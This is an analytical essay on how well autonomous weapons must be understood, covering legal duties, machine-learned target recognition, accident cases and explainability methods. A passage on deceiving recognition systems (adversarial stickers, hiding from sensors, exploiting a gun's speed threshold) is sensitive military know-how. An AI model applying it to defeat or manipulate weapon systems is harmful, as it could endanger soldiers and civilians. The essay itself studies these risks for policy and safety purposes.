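# How well must autonomous weapons be understood? Complexity, trust and adequate understanding

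## Autonomous weapons and the people who must understand them

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once a person has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Examples include sea mines, guns that shoot down missiles seconds before they reach a ship, and some drones that circle over an area until their sensors detect something to strike. Because nobody approves each target, whoever activates such a weapon has to judge in advance what it will do. States and scholars have not agreed on how well that person, and the people who build, test and approve the weapon, must understand it.

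The definition follows *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper first published in October 2025 by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict. It classifies weapons by how they come to strike, regardless of the technology inside. It includes mines with pressure fuses but excludes drones that only steer themselves, missiles that lock on to a target a person has already chosen, and software that recommends targets to human staff.

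In September 2026, 128 countries agreed on a text that defines these weapons in a similar way, according to AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Aurel Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) describes the core of the definition as a combination of weapons and other components that can identify, select and engage a target, resulting in loss of life, without a human operator intervening. States still dispute what this definition covers. An earlier draft from the UN expert group that negotiated the text, CCW GGE (2025), clarified that a weapon can count as autonomous even if an operator set the parameters of its targets. For example, an operator who tells a weapon to look for tanks has not chosen which tank it attacks.

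### From activation to attack

Suppose an army wants an autonomous weapon that attacks tanks. Its developers first choose a target profile, the general pattern of sensor readings that will trigger an attack. For a tank, the profile might combine a shape, a heat signature, a speed and a direction of travel. An operator then sets the limits of the mission, such as an area and a time window, and activates the weapon. Its sensors then measure heat, light, movement, sound and radar returns from the surroundings. Software compares these readings with the profile, and if the match is close enough, the weapon fires, detonates or dives.

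Each link can fail independently. The profile may also fit things that are not tanks. A sensor may read badly in fog, the software or the fuse may malfunction, and a munition may select the right vehicle but miss it. On many systems an operator watches and can break off the attack, but the weapon is still autonomous because the strike goes ahead if the operator does nothing.

A soldier who fires a guided missile at a tank knows which tank it is, where it is and roughly when the missile will arrive. The user of an autonomous weapon knows the category of target and the area and period in which the weapon may strike. At activation, the user is unlikely to know which object will trigger a strike, exactly when and where it will happen, or who will be nearby. The user must therefore judge all the possible strikes. The ICRC concludes that, before activation, commanders must make sure that every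 one of them would be lawful, across the entire area and period, allowing for any reasonably foreseeable change in circumstances.

That conclusion depends on the contested legal premise that the attack begins at activation. One could argue instead that it begins when a particular vehicle triggers the weapon. The ICRC replies that the law requires people to make the assessments, and that by definition no person takes part in the selection after activation. It also points out that several treaty rules on landmines apply from the moment a soldier lays the mine. This reply is strong for a munition that has flown beyond radio contact, but weaker for a gun with a supervisor at the console, who can still assess something after activation, if only for a few seconds.

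### What machine learning changes

Nothing described so far requires artificial intelligence. In an older system, a programmer writes the recognition rule. A gun that defends a ship against missiles could treat an object as a threat if it flies faster than a set speed on a course that will bring it within a set distance of the ship. Anyone with access to the code can read the rule, argue about the numbers and work out which objects would satisfy it.

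It is much harder to write down a rule for "tank, seen from above, half hidden by a tree". Machine learning instead fits a model to examples. Developers collect many images and label each one, for example as a tank or a lorry. A training program feeds the images through a model that contains many adjustable numbers, often millions, compares the output with the labels, and changes the numbers slightly to reduce the errors. It repeats this until the model sorts the examples well. The developers can then freeze the numbers and install the model in the weapon, where it scores how closely each new image resembles a tank. If the score is above a chosen threshold, the software treats the object as a target.

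The frozen model is still a rule, because the same image will produce the same score. But the rule was learned from examples, and no line in it reads "has a turret". The fitted numbers may respond to turrets, to track marks in mud, or to the kind of field where the photographed tanks happened to stand. Developers can measure how often the model is right on the images they have, but this doesn't establish how well it will do on different images, which is often what matters in war. If the model keeps learning in the field, its behaviour can also change after deployment. The ICRC is particularly concerned about weapons whose functioning can change after an attack has begun, because they may then apply force in ways the user did not foresee.

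### Duties that fall on people

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, has no general rule written for autonomous weapons, but it applies to them as it does to any other weapon. Its duties of distinction, proportionality and precautions bear most directly on the person who activates such a weapon.

Distinction means that attacks may target only combatants and military objectives, never civilians or civilian objects. An object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage at the time. Tanks, warships and military radars generally pass this test by their nature, and will probably still pass it an hour later. A hotel passes it only while, say, troops are staying there. In the ICRC's examples, a target profile based on the sonar signature, shape and course of an enemy submarine is unlikely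 to fit a merchant ship, but a profile for utility trucks that enemy soldiers have taken over will also fit the trucks in which civilians are fleeing. People are even harder to distinguish, because a soldier who lays down a rifle to surrender and one who is about to shoulder a rifle may produce similar sensor readings, and the law protects only the one who is surrendering.

Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The attacker must judge this before the attack, and both the harm and the advantage depend on time and place. An enemy vehicle alone on a road is a different case from the same vehicle beside a market, even if the sensor readings that match the target profile are identical. The attacker must also count reasonably foreseeable indirect harm, such as the effects on a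 city of damage to its power supply.

The duty of precautions requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose weapons and methods that limit civilian harm, to warn civilians where circumstances permit, and to call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or the harm would be excessive. "Feasible" means practically possible in the situation, taking military considerations into account. In the ICRC's view, a self-deactivation mechanism does not satisfy this duty by itself. If another available weapon would let a person intervene to spare civilians, the commander may have to use it instead.

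These duties bind people because states and armed groups act only through people. The main treaty text on precautions addresses several of these duties to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". A machine can measure and compare, but it cannot owe a duty or be held accountable for a breach. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, record a consensus among governments in the UN expert group that humans must retain responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons, since accountability cannot pass to machines. The consensus does not settle how much the responsible person must know.

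### Commander, operator, developer, tester, reviewer

Several people contribute to an attack, and each sees a different part of the weapon. The developer sets the target profile by choosing the sensors and writing or training the recognition software. The tester runs the weapon under stated conditions and records how it performs. The legal reviewer examines whether the state may lawfully use the weapon at all. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty supplementing the Geneva Conventions, requires states parties to determine whether using a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The commander decides to use the weapon in a given attack. The operator sets it up, activates it and, where the design allows, supervises it. In a small drone unit, the commander and the operator may well be the same person.

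The reviewer considers a weapon's normal or expected use, possibly years before any war, while the commander must decide whether to use it against a specific enemy at a specific place and time. A weapon can therefore pass its review and still be unlawful to use near a particular village. Reviews also go out of date, and the ICRC holds that a state must review a weapon again if a software change, such as a newly trained model, affects how it selects or engages targets. The commander will usually know the developer's and the tester's work only through manuals, training and reports, and so will decide without any information these leave out.

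### Present practice

In 2025 the ICRC reported that armed forces typically used autonomous weapons only against things that are military by nature, such as incoming missiles, radars and warships. Most of the weapons operated where there were no civilians, or behind barriers that kept civilians out. Many stood in a fixed position, and operators watched almost all of the weapons in real time and could intervene. Examples include active protection systems, which typically shoot at rockets about to hit a vehicle, and close-in guns. Mines were the main exception. Armies used them far more loosely, and the harm to civilians led an overwhelming majority of states to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997.

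The ICRC also listed trends away from this restraint. Militaries were rapidly bringing AI into targeting, developing swarms (groups of weapons that coordinate), giving weapons more autonomy, and widening the range of targets and situations, for example with offensive loitering munitions.

Much of the public evidence since then comes from Ukraine. *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones* (McAuliffe, 2026) reports that both sides have fielded drones that use AI to recognise targets, navigate and guide themselves in, though fully autonomous drones do not yet dominate the battlefield. Some of this AI helps a human pilot, such as software that picks out a camouflaged tank in a forest, an example from The New York Times' *Enter the killer robots*. A drone with such software is not an autonomous weapon as long as the pilot then makes the choice.

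Reports of drones that go further are multiplying, but their quality is uneven:

- Frontliner's *How Russia's approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine* describes the V2U, a Russian strike drone that Ukrainian forces intercepted near Pokrovsk in October 2025, as identifying and selecting targets independently. It describes the Geran-4, which Russia unveiled in 2026, in similar terms.
- Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, reports that drones with autonomous guidance struck Kyiv on 2 December 2026, and adds that some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator. Guidance may mean no more than navigation without satellites, so the Kyiv strike does not show that the drones selected their own targets.
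- A Ukrainian drone developer, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, claims that around mid-2024 ten drones near Chasiv Yar cut their communications link, searched for Russian soldiers and killed them with no human input. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that Kyiv has not confirmed the test and that Ukraine officially fields no such systems.

The Chasiv Yar claim rests on the word of one man in the drone industry, who spoke about two years after the event, and drones without a data link may leave few records against which to check it. If the claim is true, it departs from the practice the ICRC described in 2025, in which autonomous weapons were aimed at objects, not people. Together, the reports make it likely that offensive weapons with onboard target selection have reached the front, but they do not show how often soldiers let them select targets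 alone. No new treaty is imminent, because a UN conference in November 2026 ended without a mandate to negotiate one. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this to American and Russian opposition.

### A ship's gun and a loitering munition

Two weapons, both simplified composites, mark out the range over which people disagree about understanding.

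The first is a warship's close-in defence gun, a rapid-firing, radar-aimed cannon. In automatic mode, the radar tracks whatever approaches the ship and a computer works out its speed and course. The gun fires at objects within limits that programmers set and the crew can look up. An engagement lasts seconds and takes place within a few kilometres of the ship. The crew switches on automatic mode when it expects an attack, watches the display and can order the gun to stop. Navies have carried guns of this kind for decades, and this one has a long record of test firings, exercises and service at sea, in conditions much like those it will face. It could still fire on a friendly aircraft whose course brings it within the limits.

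The other weapon is a loitering munition, a small drone with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives into it. It carries a camera and a model that its developers trained on images of armoured vehicles, most of them taken over green farmland. The model did well on test images of the same kind, and it does not change in flight. The army now sends the munition to a dry region of stony plains and small towns, where the enemy drives other vehicles and civilians use tracked diggers. If the commander allows a search area ten kilometres on each side for forty minutes, the munition may strike anything in those hundred square kilometres that scores above the threshold, and enemy jamming may cut the radio link the operator needs to call off a strike. Armoured vehicles are military by nature, so the intended target raises little difficulty, but it is uncertain whether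 the model still picks out armoured vehicles, and only those, in a landscape from which its developers had almost no pictures.

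## What makes an autonomous weapon's behaviour complex

The ship's gun has thousands of parts, and an engineer might need months to learn them all, but could study them one at a time. If the radar measures speed correctly and the computer compares that speed with the right limit, the gun will respond as the manual describes. In a complicated system like this, someone who has checked every part has largely checked the whole. In a complex system, the effect of one part depends on the state of the others, so a person can know every part and still not know what they will do together.

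*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a 2016 report by the American defence analyst Paul Scharre, describes how eight F-22 fighters on their first deployment to the Pacific lost all their onboard computer systems as they crossed the international date line. Everyone involved knew the date line existed, but no test had revealed what the software would do there.

Interaction matters so much because each yes-or-no condition that might affect a weapon doubles the number of possible situations. Ten conditions, such as whether there is dust, whether it is dusk and whether the enemy is jamming, make 1,024 different situations. Twenty make 1,048,576.

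Fewer measurements are needed if the conditions don't interact. Take the score that recognition software gives to a tank. If dust always lowers the score by the same amount, whatever the other conditions, and the other nineteen conditions work the same way, then 21 measurements are enough: one with every condition absent and one for each condition alone. The score for any combination can then be found by addition. If conditions can also interact in pairs, as when dust lowers the score more at dusk, the 190 pairs must be measured too, for a total of 211. If any combination may have an effect of its own, all 1,048,576 combinations must be measured. Real weapons lie somewhere between these extremes, and their makers often don't know how much the conditions interact.

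### Where the complexity comes from

The loitering munition's complexity starts inside its recognition model. The effect of each number in the model depends on the others and on the image, so an engineer who reads them all may still not notice that the model has learned to recognise the background instead of the tank. *Increasing complexity* (Kayser and Pletsch, 2023), a study for the Dutch peace organisation PAX, describes an algorithm meant to tell huskies from wolves. It had learned to treat snow as the mark of a wolf, because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background. Scharre cites a 2015 experiment in which image classifiers labelled images that looked to people like static or wavy lines as animals and other objects, with more than 99.6 per cent confidence. No person would make these mistakes, so they are hard to imagine in advance.

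Fixing a model can also have side effects. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, warn that repeatedly tuning a model for one theatre may make it worse in others, including places that were in its original training data. For example, an army that hurriedly adapts its munition to stony plains could make it perform worse over farmland without noticing.

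Kayser and Pletsch accept that combining readings from several sensors can help to confirm a target, since a digger that resembles a tank on camera may look quite different to a heat sensor. But they worry that fusion, the merging of data from several sensors, makes it less clear which characteristics will trigger an attack. Suppose the fusion software gives more weight to heat whenever dust obscures the camera. The camera image would keep the munition away from a digger with a hot engine on a clear day but might not on a dusty one, even though both sensors and the software are working as designed. Sensors can also interfere with one another. Jeffrey Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, describes how radars of the US Army's Patriot air-defence system produced "ghost tracks" of missiles that did not exist when they stood close together and followed the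 same aircraft. These false tracks were a factor in one of the system's shootdowns of friendly aircraft in 2003.

A weapon's surroundings also produce combinations of conditions that no designer listed. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five American missile launches because its satellites had picked up sunlight reflecting off clouds. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, thought a first strike with only five missiles made no sense, and reported a malfunction. Kayser and Pletsch give the more ordinary example of civilians searching a destroyed tank for scrap metal. The wreck may still match the target profile while they are on it.

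Enemies, unlike the weather, may deliberately try to deceive a weapon. Kayser and Pletsch mention a test in which marines evaded a recognition system by hiding in boxes or doing somersaults. They also describe a sticker that made an algorithm read a stop sign as a speed limit, and a 3D-printed turtle whose shell pattern made an algorithm classify it as a gun. An enemy could use such tricks to hide a tank or to draw fire on to a civilian object. Simple weapons are vulnerable as well. If the enemy works out the speed below which the ship's gun ignores an object, a slower missile may get through. Scharre calls this exploitation of a system's predictable responses "behavioural hacking". Experience with a weapon can therefore go out of date because the enemy has learned how the weapon responds.

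Adding other machines multiplies the interactions that can affect a weapon's behaviour. Fifty drones that can all affect one another form 50 × 49 ÷ 2 = 1,225 pairs, and a fifty-first drone adds another fifty. Kayser and Pletsch define a true swarm as one in which the drones exchange sensor data and adapt to it without instructions from an operator. Kayser and Pletsch also warn of error cascades, in which one drone's malfunction changes what the others do.

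A cascade can start without a malfunction. Suppose each drone accepts slightly weaker evidence of a tank if a neighbour has just reported one nearby. This rule is reasonable because tanks tend to travel together. But if one drone mistakes a digger for a tank, its neighbours become more likely to make the same mistake, and their reports then influence drones further away. The swarm may end up attacking a building site even though every drone has followed its rule. A central controller would replace the 1,225 pairs with fifty links, but the enemy could then disable the whole swarm by jamming or destroying the controller. When Kayser and Pletsch wrote, most of the swarms on public display were simpler, and their drones followed a remote operator or a programmed route.

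Interactions between opposing machines are harder still to study, because neither side shows the other its software. Scharre compares them to the stock market crash of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones index lost nearly 10 per cent in minutes. An automated program had sold shares unusually fast, and other firms' high-speed trading programs reacted. Researchers still disputed the causes when he wrote, and prosecutors had charged a trader with manipulating the market, but most analyses found that the programs made the fall worse. Stock exchanges can suspend trading when prices drop too quickly, but armies at war have no outside body that can pause the fighting.

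People are part of the system as well. In December 2024 the American cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a fighter from its own carrier group over the Red Sea and narrowly missed another. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that Navy investigators found the data link between ships and aircraft had been down for about three hours that evening, and the system that identifies friendly aircraft had been malfunctioning for weeks. Commanders had switched some jets from strike missions to air defence, which surprised the cruiser's captain, and the cruiser's crew believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed. The Washington Times (2025) adds that a new shift had come on duty without knowing about the identification fault. The crew therefore couldn't allow for the fault when its displays labelled the returning jets "unknown".

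Software updates change systems that users have only just learned. Ding reports that upgrades meant to let the Patriot engage targets automatically also made it more complex. His clearest example is the destroyer USS John S. McCain, which had a modernised navigation system with touch-screen controls. The captain often ran the system in backup mode, partly because he could not understand some of the automated functions. That mode removed built-in safeguards and let crew at different stations take over the steering. In August 2017, confusion over who had control led the ship to collide with an oil tanker, killing ten sailors.

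Leaving software unchanged does not make it safe either. In 1991 a Patriot battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to stop a missile that killed 28 American soldiers. Its software had a timing error that grew the longer the computer ran. Engineers had already written a correction, but nobody treated it as urgent because the specialists did not expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it.

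### Perrow's normal accidents

The American sociologist Charles Perrow offered a general explanation of such events in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He classified technologies by whether they are interactively complex, meaning that their parts interact in ways operators cannot foresee or readily see, and whether they are tightly coupled, meaning that trouble in one part spreads to the next before anyone has time to intervene. A dam is tightly coupled, but its parts interact in fairly obvious ways. A university is full of unexpected interactions, but has plenty of slack in which to sort them out. A nuclear power station is both interactively complex and tightly coupled. Perrow thought serious accidents were "normal" in such systems, by which he meant that they followed from how the system was built, not that they were frequent.

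His main example was the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in 1979. Moisture from a leaking seal got into an unrelated system, which shut off two cooling pumps. Emergency pumps started, but a valve they needed had been left closed, and a repair tag hid the light that would have shown this. The reactor shut down automatically but stayed hot, and the pressure rose. A relief valve opened as designed but then stuck open, and its warning light failed too. By Scharre's account, all this took 13 seconds. The operators took eight minutes to find the closed valve and two hours and twenty minutes to find the stuck relief valve. Each fault was minor and preventable, but nobody had foreseen the combination. Two of the parts involved, the emergency pumps and the relief valve, were there for safety.

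Perrow also thought, as Ding summarises, that organisations running such systems face contradictory demands. Tight coupling requires central authority, because there is no time to debate, while complexity requires people on the spot who understand the system and are free to improvise. An organisation that provides one of these will tend to lack the other.

Scharre applied the theory to autonomous weapons, and his argument depends more on coupling than on complexity. A person who approves each shot can stop after the first error, so one error need not lead to another. Scharre compares this person to a circuit breaker. Without that person, a weapon may repeat the same error until it runs out of ammunition.

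He illustrates this with three anti-radar weapons that could all carry the same seeker. The HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a known or likely radar. The Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition, can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours but can strike only once. A hypothetical autonomous drone with several missiles could strike repeatedly. If the seeker mistakes civilian radars for military ones, the same error is likely to cause very different amounts of damage depending on which weapon carries it. Copies of a weapon also share their software, so a whole fleet can fail in the same way at once, whereas thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make exactly the same mistake.

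Scharre adds that rare failures become common with enough use. If a weapon wrongly attacks in one of every 10,000 encounters with friendly aircraft, a campaign with a million encounters will produce about a hundred such attacks.

Any machine with a constant chance of failure, including a rifle, will eventually have an accident, so this part of the argument has little to do with autonomous weapons in particular. The stronger points are that errors can multiply before anyone stops them, and that nobody can estimate the failure rate well if the dangerous interactions are unknown. The theory also applies differently to the two recurring weapons. The gun is very tightly coupled, since its supervisor has only seconds to react, but its rule is simple. The munition is more complex, and how tightly it is coupled depends on the radio link. A single munition with one warhead can make only one fatal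 mistake, but if the army launches fifty with the same model and the enemy jams the link, the army may not discover the mistake until all fifty have struck.

### Organisations that rarely fail

Some organisations run dangerous technology for decades with very few accidents. Todd LaPorte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts studied them in the 1980s and 1990s as "high-reliability organisations", and an AIhub article (2019) connects this work with Scharre's writing on autonomous weapons. These organisations train hard, worry constantly about failure and learn from near misses. They centralise authority in some situations and hand it to experienced people on the spot in others. If they can do both, Perrow's dilemma is less severe than he thought.

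The American submarine service is the best evidence. Between 1915 and 1963 it lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat, about one every three years. After the USS Thresher sank in 1963, the Navy introduced SUBSAFE, a programme of strict controls on design, materials, construction and testing. According to testimony from 2003 that Scharre cites, the Navy had lost no submarine certified under the programme. Scharre accepts the achievement but doubts that it will be repeated elsewhere. Few other parts of the American armed forces work this way, and Soviet and Russian submarines have had far more accidents. Ding adds that much of the research looked at operations outside combat, where organisations could protect safety from competing goals.

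In *Army of None* (2018), Scharre contrasts how the US Army and Navy use two highly automated air defence systems. The Army uses Patriot, and the Navy uses Aegis, which links a warship's radars, computers and missiles. Aegis crews put great effort into deciding beforehand what the automation may do and when, while an Army investigation criticised the Patriot community for "trusting the system without question". In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) also compare the two and find that Patriot practice relied more on the machine and Aegis practice more on people. They conclude that organisations can use much the same technology in very different ways.

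Relying more on human judgement also carries risks. In July 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The system had correctly shown the aircraft climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending, as an attacker might. Ding offers two possible reasons. First, the display did not show how fast altitude was changing, so the crew had to compare readings taken at different times in the middle of a fight. An engineer with combat experience had argued unsuccessfully for such an indicator years earlier. Second, the computer may have given the airliner a new track number and reassigned the old one to an American aircraft that was coming in to land. If so, the crew would have received data on the wrong plane when they asked about the old number.

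Ding argues that designers could have foreseen the problem with the reassigned number and added an alert, although it looks like one of the unforeseeable interactions Perrow describes. He traces this and other accidents to the way the American military buys software, which gives users little say until the design is almost impossible to change. His four cases are all American, and he grants that each had several causes. But his explanation, unlike its rivals, accounts for how some of the complexity got into the system.

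The Gettysburg was an Aegis ship too. Investigators called the shootdown entirely avoidable, and U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes it to too little joint training, poor group cohesion and a lack of "forceful backup", the Navy's term for crew members speaking up to correct an error. This supports the high-reliability researchers' view that organisation matters, since most of the faults were known to someone and better practice could have caught them. The case also shows how quickly reliability can slip. The cruiser had spent nearly 60 per cent of its time at sea apart from the carrier and had been in the war zone for only a few days. A community with a good record can reduce accidents, but that record doesn't guarantee that a particular crew will perform well on a given night. The small, hastily trained units that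 are likely to fly loitering munitions will find such standards much harder to reach.

### Does more autonomy mean more complexity?

Scharre treats autonomy and complexity as independent. Officers on the Gettysburg decided whether to fire, yet the system around them was about as complex as military systems get. A landmine operates without a human once a soldier has laid it, but its mechanism is very simple. In Kayser and Pletsch's example, the mine explodes if something presses on it with a force of more than ten kilograms, so there is one yes-or-no condition and two possible situations.

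The mine's effects are still hard to foresee. The soldier who lays it knows exactly how it will respond to a footstep, but not whether an enemy, a farmer or a child will step on it, or in which year. This could be described as ignorance rather than complexity, because the soldier merely lacks information about who will pass. That is fair as far as the mechanism goes, and it means that studying the mine further would not help the soldier, whereas a fence or a timer might.

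More autonomy can remove some sources of complexity. A drone that steers itself no longer depends on a radio link or on a clean handover between shifts. Scharre describes an American base-defence system, C-RAM, that automatically marks zones around friendly aircraft where it must not fire, and does so more reliably than its operators could. But when software takes over a person's task, it also has to cope with the situations that person used to handle. A gun that fires at fast objects approaching a ship faces few such situations. Kayser and Pletsch count these simple targets among the reasons why such guns have raised far fewer concerns than newer weapons. A munition that has to find vehicles among towns, diggers and decoys needs much more elaborate software. Scharre calls this sophistication a double-edged sword because it lets a weapon work in more places but also makes it harder for its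 operator to predict.

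## Predictable, reliable, explainable and understood: four different properties

A weapon that is hard to predict may still be reliable, and an engineer may understand a weapon thoroughly without being able to say whom it will strike. Evidence of one of these properties is therefore not evidence of another. For example, a commander cannot tell from a munition's test scores where it will strike.

Reliability is how consistently a weapon performs as intended under stated conditions, so testers can measure it by counting failures. Predictability is how well a person can say beforehand what the weapon will do and what effects it will have. A weapon is explainable to the extent that someone can give the reasons for a particular output in a form people can use. Understanding is a property of people, and it can be functional or mechanistic. Functional understanding means knowing what the weapon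 can do, where it fails and what effects to expect, while mechanistic understanding means knowing how its internal processes produce its behaviour. A person can have either kind without the other.

### How the properties come apart

Suppose testers run two recognition models on the same 1,000 images, 100 of which show dusty scenes, and each model gets 50 wrong. All of model A's errors are in dusty images, while model B's are spread evenly. Both models are 95 per cent reliable under the test conditions. But a commander who knows model A's weakness can use it only on clear days, since it made no errors on the 900 clear images. Model B would do no better on clear days than on dusty ones. If the army then moves to a region where 80 per cent of scenes are dusty, model A will probably be wrong about 40 per cent of the time, and model B still only 5 per cent.

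*Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues* (2022) separates predictability from reliability because a failure can be predictable. A reliability figure also means little unless the conditions it applies to are stated. *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* proposes asking whether a system is reliable for a given task when a particular user operates it.

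Even a weapon that never malfunctions can be unpredictable. The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) distinguishes a narrow sense of predictability, knowing how a weapon carries out its task, from a broad sense, knowing what will result in particular circumstances. A landmine and an anti-radar munition that always dives at the same type of signal are predictable in the narrow sense but not the broad one. Machine-learned software can make a weapon unpredictable in the narrow sense too.

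By contrast, few sailors in the ship's gun crew could explain how the radar's software separates a missile from the clutter of waves, but they know from drills and decades of records what the gun will fire at. Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, argues that a soldier who knows when such a weapon will and won't work does not also need to be able to explain its behaviour. Wood compares opaque AI systems to animals in combat roles. A handler can learn to predict a dog's behaviour without knowing what happens in its brain.

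Article 36, a British organisation named after the treaty article on weapon reviews, argues that people can't predict what a system will do unless they understand it sufficiently. This objection has little force against the gun, but it is a strong one against the loitering munition. A weapon's past performance is a guide to its future performance only while conditions stay similar, and someone who has no idea what the weapon responds to can't tell which changes matter. The munition was reliable in tests over farmland, but nobody could explain its scores, so its commander doesn't know whether it would still be reliable over stones instead of ploughed earth.

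Explainability doesn't guarantee reliability either. A munition with the rule "attack anything with a hot engine" would make terrible mistakes, even though its developer could explain every one of them.

Learned models are hard to understand because they are complex, not because their workings are hidden. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the field, told Canadian parliamentarians, in testimony on openparliament.ca, that such systems are very easy to look into. Kroll, in *The fallacy of inscrutability*, argues that people can always understand software at a higher level, through its design goals and its inputs, outputs and outcomes. This is functional understanding, and for the munition it extends little beyond the kinds of images people have tested.

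### Reconstructing a strike afterwards

Traceability is the ability to reconstruct afterwards the data, design choices and steps behind an output. For the munition, this might require the image from its camera, the score, the threshold, the model version, the training images and the limits the operator set.

A perfect record of this kind can still leave the output unexplained. Investigators might establish that the model gave a digger a score of 0.93 when the threshold was 0.90, without learning why the score was so high. Conversely, developers may have good tools for explaining scores but be unable to use them because the munition destroyed the only copy of the image when it exploded.

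*Through a Glass, Darkly* (Marijan 2025) quotes an Israeli colonel who was sometimes "satisfied with traceability, not explainability" in an AI system he used. He wanted to follow and monitor the critical parts of the process without knowing what every artificial neuron was doing. Marijan replies that investigators of a possible war crime also need some explainability, to establish whether the system malfunctioned or a person made the decision that caused the harm. For example, the log of the strike on the digger would show that the operator kept to the permitted area, but not whether the model had a flaw that the developers should have found.

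### Holland Michel's framework

*The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a study for UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, set out a framework for these properties. As Marijan summarises it, technical predictability concerns whether a system performs as its testing or training data would lead people to expect, and operational predictability concerns whether its users can anticipate its actions.

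Suppose the munition's model recognises armoured vehicles as well on the stony plains as it did over farmland. Its technical predictability is high, but the commander still can't say whether it will strike after three minutes or thirty-nine, in open country or beside a town, because that depends on where the vehicles go. Now suppose the model performs erratically, but the army releases the munition over a fenced military range that contains six enemy tanks and nothing else. Its technical predictability is low, yet the commander can list almost everything it might hit.

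Holland Michel prefers "understandability" to "explainability". The word covers the person's capacity to understand as well as the system's technical features, and it doesn't imply that the machine is an agent. Understandability therefore depends on the particular person as well as the system. An engineer may be able to follow a diagnostic display that means nothing to an operator with two weeks' training. The same operator may follow a simpler display in a classroom but not at night under fire. Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand (2021), in *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, conclude that neither predictability nor understandability is static or universally measurable.

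This complicates one of the 2020 study's recommendations. According to the summary *UNIDIR New Report on the Predictability and Understandability in Military AI*, the study called for standard metrics to grade both properties. A grade would be misleading unless it also specified who was using the weapon and where.

Strength in one property can sometimes make up for weakness in another. If a weapon fails often but only in fog, its users can avoid using it in fog. If nobody can explain its outputs, a long record in similar conditions may still justify confidence in what it will do. If the record comes from different conditions, an explanation may help show whether it still applies. For example, if developers could demonstrate that the munition's model responds to hulls and turrets and ignores the ground, the farmland tests would be better evidence of how the munition would perform on the plains.

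These substitutions have limits. Traceability can help prevent another mistaken strike only after the first has happened. The properties can also weaken together. When the army moves the munition to a new theatre, the model may become less reliable, the old record may no longer be relevant, and any explanations that developers produced from farmland images may no longer describe what drives the scores.

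### How to explain an image classifier

Suppose the munition's model gives a photograph a score of 0.92 for "armoured vehicle", just above the threshold of 0.90, and a tester wants to know why.

A heat map colours the parts of the image that influenced the score most. One way to make it is to cover a small square of the photograph with grey, run the model again, note how far the score falls, and repeat for each square. An image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 196 squares of 16 by 16, so the map takes 196 runs. If covering the turret lowers the score to 0.88 but covering the track marks behind the vehicle lowers it to 0.35, the map will be brightest over the track marks. This would be useful to know, because the model may miss tanks on stony ground where they leave no marks. Faster methods calculate how much the score would change if each pixel changed slightly.

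*Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Puscas, 2022) describes LIME, a popular method that alters the input in many small ways, measures how the output changes, and lists how much each feature contributed. For a photograph, it hides random combinations of patches and fits a simple weighted sum to the resulting scores.

A heat map shows which parts of an image affect the model's score, but not why. A bright patch over the turret could mean that the model responds to the turret's shape, colour or shadow. Covering one square at a time also misses interactions between parts of the image. If either the turret or the tracks alone would produce a high score, covering one of them leaves the score high. The map then marks neither as important, even though the score would fall sharply if both were covered.

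Another method finds similar training examples. Before it calculates a score, the model converts the image into a list of perhaps several hundred numbers, and software can look for the training images whose lists are closest. This is probably the easiest explanation for an operator to read. If the nearest matches to a digger on a stony plain are tanks in ploughed fields, and none is a close match, the image is unlike the model's training examples. But the operator still has to guess what the pictures have in common, which might be the vehicle or just the angle of the light. The nearest images also may not be the ones that shaped the output. To check, developers would have to remove them, retrain the model and see whether the score changed. Retraining takes a lot of computation, so they usually estimate the effect instead.

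A counterfactual is a small change that would have produced a different result. If *x* is the original image, software searches for a new image *x′* that solves this problem:

minimise distance(*x*, *x′*) subject to score(*x′*) < 0.90

A counterfactual explanation might be that the munition would have ignored the digger if its arm had been raised. This is close to what a commander wants to know, because it helps mark the boundary between what the munition will attack and what it will leave alone. But the smallest change that would alter the munition's decision is often a faint pattern of pixels that no person would notice. Developers can restrict the search to realistic changes, for example by using a second learned model to generate them, but that model may make errors. A single counterfactual also doesn't reveal the many other small changes that might have had the same effect.

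All three methods face a timing problem in an autonomous weapon, because nobody approves each target and so nobody reads an explanation of a particular strike before it happens. Puscas distinguishes explainability, which covers what a system has already done, from display transparency, which shows people what it is doing in real time. The munition's commander has, at best, explanations of how the model handled earlier images, and must judge whether the same reasons will apply over the search area. The ICRC raises the same doubt about whether trust based on analysing training data can extend to data the system receives after deployment.

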